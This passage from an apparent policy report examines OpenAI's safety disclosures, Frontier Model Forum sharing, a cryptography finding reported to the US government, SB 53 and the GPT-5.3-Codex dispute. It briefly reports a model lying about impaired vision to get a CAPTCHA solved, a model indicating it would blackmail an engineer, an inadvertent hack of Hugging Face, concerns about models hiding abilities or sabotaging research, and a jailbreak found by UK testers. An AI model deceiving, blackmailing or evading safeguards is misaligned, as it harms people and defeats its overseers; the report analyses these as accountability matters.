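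Evidence that the companies use the channel comes almost entirely from the Forum. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had "successfully shared the covered information", including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, but it didn't name any company or describe any case. It also said the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, which would bring the channel closer to the 2023 description.

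The full agreement isn't public either. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that outsiders therefore can't tell whether or how the members enforce it.

A few examples name OpenAI. Before the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies about OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, though OpenAI also made those reports public. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it shares insights with other AI labs when it adapts its defences to real attacks, such as targeted phishing. According to a second-hand account of Bloomberg's reporting, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models.

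This is real cooperation, but a company has a commercial interest in stopping theft and copying. It has much less to gain from telling competitors that its own new model can help someone build a weapon. There is no public example of OpenAI sending or receiving such a warning.

The most visible exchange between companies came in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated abuse. Anthropic's assessment of GPT-4.1 was published four months after the model's launch, and OpenAI never issued a system card for it. The companies tested models that were already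 on the market, so the tests gave nobody advance warning.

The Forum could make its channel easier to judge without revealing anything dangerous. It could publish how many warnings its members sent each year in each of the three categories, or have an outsider check the records and report whether members have ever used the channel to warn each other about dangerous capabilities.

### The cryptography warning

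The clearest case of OpenAI warning a government became public on 5 December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that they had "promptly reported these weaknesses to the US government" and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

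Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies had confirmed the central point, announcing that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported the announcement, which didn't name the companies. The disclosure is better supported than anything known about the Forum's channel because the recipient has acknowledged it.

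It is harder to check whether OpenAI reported its findings "promptly", because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs and the Trump administration had been discussing the matter privately since the summer, and that the companies had told both the NSA and CAISI. That suggests OpenAI didn't wait until shortly before the public announcement to tell the government, but it doesn't show when OpenAI's researchers first knew.

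Britain, whose request had prompted the Bletchley statement, heard about the discovery indirectly. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that his agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. He called the discovery new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms and said questions about who had made the discovery were "for NSA".

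This doesn't breach the Bletchley statement, which didn't promise to warn governments, and it fits the Seoul wording on home governments. But an ally's access to such a warning can depend on what the US government chooses to pass on.

Information shared with a government may also not reach the people at risk. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the US government would not identify the affected encryption and that the experts who could explain the problem were staying quiet. Soghoian wanted the government to brief cryptographers, let them talk, and have NIST rather than the NSA speak on its behalf. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks other countries' codes, so it may have reasons to keep a weakness secret. The companies have a reasonable case for withholding their methods, which could help attackers before defenders have switched to newer standards.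 But the public still has to take the seriousness of the problem largely on trust.

Someone reviewing OpenAI's record in October 2026 would have found no sign of this warning, although by VandeHei's account the talks had been going on for months. The lack of any public example of a dangerous-capability warning through the Forum is therefore weak evidence that no company has sent one. OpenAI also can't ask for credit for warnings that nobody can see. The Forum acknowledges in an issue brief (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) that voluntary government briefings may be informal and shaped by mutual agreement, so even an auditor may not find much of a paper trail.

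### Measured against the UK paper

The British government's 2023 paper suggested that developers report to authorities from before a model's training until after its release. OpenAI's visible sharing has mostly happened around release. None of its published accounts of working with the two institutes describes telling them about a training run before it began or reporting to them regularly at checkpoints during training. The nearest equivalents are the UK institute's access to prototype safeguards and the cryptography findings, which came from models OpenAI had not released.

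The US government may see much more than this. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He didn't say whose models these were. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a reprint of a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering requiring that it see any significant findings first.

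OpenAI has publicly reported at least one incident. In July 2026 its models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In late August OpenAI published a report saying it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The UK paper had suggested reporting incidents to the authorities and sharing the lessons with other AI companies. A public report shares the lessons, but a government that first learned of such an attack in August would have had little chance to help contain it.

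## How did researchers and legislators respond, and what does the law now require?

Two research groups ranked AI companies on safety, one placing OpenAI first and the other second, but neither counted how often it launched a model without a system card. California has since made some of this reporting compulsory. Since January 2026, its law SB 53 has required a safety report at or before the launch of any model trained with computing power above a set threshold. It is unclear whether GPT-4.1 would have met that threshold, because OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power it used to train the model.

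### Three scorecards

Wang and colleagues measured how well companies had kept the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), against an average of 53%.

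OpenAI got full marks for information sharing but 71% for public reporting, the commitment closest to a system card. The average for public reporting was 64%, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia all scored higher than OpenAI. It lost points on reporting limitations and on saying which uses are appropriate, which is surprising because its system cards are meant to describe both. This may be partly because the scoring was strict, counting a limitation only if it was specific to the model rather than true of AI in general.

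OpenAI received full marks for information sharing mostly because of its agreements and memberships. It earned the point for sharing with government through its 2024 agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. Companies earned another point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, largely through membership in the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement only in March 2025, three months after the cut-off.

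The cut-off also came before GPT-4.1, though a later date might not have changed much. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, so a missing card for a lesser model would not have lowered OpenAI's score. Nor would a missing card for GPT-4 Turbo, if OpenAI had replaced it as its flagship by the end of 2024.

In December 2025 Stanford CRFM, a research centre that studies large AI models, scored OpenAI's openness about its models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI scored on only one of the first 29 questions, which cover training data and computing resources. It got that point because it had named its web crawler in the Bletchley statement and explained there how site owners can block it. Several of the zeros came from vague passages in the system card, such as one that mentions "rigorous filtering" without describing the filters.

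OpenAI never presented its system cards as a full account of how it trains models, so these zeros don't show that it broke a commitment. But one of the zeros is for the amount of computing power used in training, which SB 53 uses to define a frontier model.

The most recent scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent companies a survey, which OpenAI answered. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI came second with a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition.

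OpenAI's B- for information sharing is weak evidence about its system cards, because none of the ten indicators in that area covers whether a company issues a report with each launch. The indicators include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, reports incidents to governments and answers the institute's own survey. The institute recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold, which OpenAI had not offered to do in its Bletchley statement.

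### The April 2025 framework revision

Individual critics addressed missing reports more directly. Several spoke up in April 2025, when OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework the same week it released GPT-4.1. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, as writing that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments." Adler objected that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

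Adler was also "overall happy" to see the update, and noted that OpenAI wasn't strictly required to produce one. Other specialists praised the update's clearer risk categories and its greater attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards.

OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It said it would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called this a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. An unnamed safety researcher from outside OpenAI found the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release.

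Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology connected the revision to system cards, criticising its focus on "frontier" models because companies had used technical definitions of that word as an excuse for not publishing safety evaluations of powerful new models. Companies were releasing new models well before the promised documentation, or without any, and she concluded that "voluntary commitments only go so far."

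The dates also weaken OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI published the revised framework on 15 April, the day after the model's launch. If so, the passage that its spokesperson later cited to CyberScoop wasn't public when the model came out, although OpenAI may already have been following it internally. CyberScoop gives the opposite order, calling GPT-4.1 the first model released since OpenAI announced the changes.

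### What California's legislators objected to

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, written by state senator Scott Wiener, on 29 September 2025. The law's text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), includes a finding that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The legislature concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. The finding doesn't name OpenAI or any other company.

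The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made a similar complaint in its analysis from that month, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It said that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth" between developers, which can make some models look safer just because their developers disclosed less. Wiener's statement in the analysis covers safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, but not missing safety reports.

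The committee also used system cards to argue for regulation. OpenAI had told the British government that its cards served accountability, and the committee cited the GPT-4 card to show that models can deceive people. In one test, the model tried to hire a worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and claimed to be a person with impaired vision. The committee took another example from an Anthropic card, in which a model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer.

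### What SB 53 requires

The full set of duties applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI accepts that the law applies to it.

| What the developer must provide | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | Before or at deployment |
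| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | The public | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days |
| Summary of assessed catastrophic risks from using models internally | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
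| Warning of an incident that could imminently kill or seriously injure people | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

A transparency report must give facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this counts as the report. Developers may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security if published, but they generally have to describe what kind of information they cut and why, and keep the original for five years.

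OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, shows what a developer can disclose about outside testing. OpenAI wrote that the US and British government institutes both had early access. The British testers took about ten hours to find a jailbreak that worked on roughly 78% of a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

The law requires much narrower disclosure than OpenAI's system cards usually provide. The required risk assessments cover catastrophes, defined as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in a specified way, for instance by giving expert help with a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law doesn't require results on bias, factual errors or everyday misuse. A report could probably have omitted GPT-4.1's poor score on an academic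 jailbreak test and still complied.

SB 53 is stricter about timing than anything OpenAI said in 2023. For a model above the threshold, it is now illegal to publish the report three months late, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's card. A limited launch doesn't postpone the deadline unless the developer is giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. If the underlying model was large enough, OpenAI could no longer argue, as it did with deep research, that the card was due only before wider access.

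SB 53's duty to report incidents covers only "critical safety incidents", which must involve death or injury, an actual catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI's discovery of weaknesses in widely used cryptography doesn't obviously fit any of these, though it might appear in a confidential summary of internal risks. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to warn each other, so the Frontier Model Forum's channel is still voluntary.

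Other states have followed. The Future of Life Institute lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 alongside SB 53 as state laws in force or due to take effect.

### Would SB 53 have covered GPT-4.1?

SB 53 wasn't in force in April 2025, but it would rule out two of the possible excuses for not publishing a card for GPT-4.1. Selling a model to developers counts as deploying it, even if the public can't use it in ChatGPT. Calling GPT-4.1 a fine-tuned model wouldn't help either, because the California Legislature counts the computing power used in the original training run together with that used in any later fine-tuning.

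The answer would then depend on whether the total exceeded 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI hasn't published the total, and the law doesn't require a transparency report to include it. If OpenAI released a similar model today without a card and said it was below the threshold, outsiders could check that claim only by estimating the total themselves.

An earlier version of the bill would probably have required a transparency report for GPT-4.1. Under that draft, according to the same committee's analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a large developer had to publish a report when it deployed a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose one. The 10²⁶ figure determined which companies were covered, not which of their models, so GPT-4.1 would have needed a report if OpenAI had qualified as a large developer. Legislators later excluded models below the threshold, one of several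 changes that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says they made to answer opponents. They also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The narrower law is defensible. The legislature wanted to concentrate on the most advanced systems, and a company that releases many small models would otherwise have to assess each for catastrophic risk. But training keeps getting more efficient, so a fixed threshold may miss increasingly capable models. Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, warning that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security." SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ figure, but it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

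SB 53 doesn't fully settle what counts as a new system, either. It requires a report for a "substantially modified" frontier model, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The first public accusation that OpenAI had broken the law came within weeks of it taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required.

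According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's "High" cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.3-Codex required extra protections against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages research or hides its abilities. OpenAI replied that the protections were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had not shown that ability.

OpenAI had set out this reading in the system card. In a note there, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had "recently realized" that the wording could give the impression that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. OpenAI also made two admissions in the card that help the critics. It had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, which would not have been adequate as a safeguard against the risks in question.

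Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the launch. This criticism is fair even if OpenAI's reading is right, because a company that interprets its own safety rule on the day it releases a model has little reason to choose the stricter meaning. Still, the critics could make such a detailed case largely because OpenAI had published the system card.

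No finding for or against OpenAI has come to light. California's Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Good faith may not be a complete defence, because SB 53 excuses only false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The separate duty to comply with a published framework has no such exception.

### OpenAI's new framework and the EU code

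On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations. The document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the safety framework OpenAI uses under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act.

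The EU's default threshold for its strictest rules is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and regulators can also consider factors such as how many users a model has. The EU's rules are therefore more likely than California's to cover a model like GPT-4.1.

For covered models, OpenAI says it records its risk assessments in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it treats as the equivalent of California's transparency report. Under the code, this report goes to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI also says it publishes details in system cards "or in other reporting" when a model launches, so it has not committed to using system cards specifically.

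In the EU, OpenAI says it will update a Model Report if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. It will also consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer under the code's criteria, or if a more capable model is due within a month. At the pace of OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026, the last exception could apply often.

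The new framework covers harmful manipulation, a risk that OpenAI had dropped from its voluntary policy. OpenAI presumably restored it because of the EU code, since California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include it. The change is modest so far, as OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and still thinks monitoring after release usually works better than testing beforehand.

The framework OpenAI has designated for SB 53 may also make it harder to repeat the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. That complaint was about a specific rule in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI now says covers practices that can go beyond the law. The SB 53 framework is more general. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and no deployment while risks exceed acceptable levels. OpenAI could still break the law by making misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But if it ignores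 a detailed rule in the Preparedness Framework, critics may no longer be able to argue that this alone violates SB 53.
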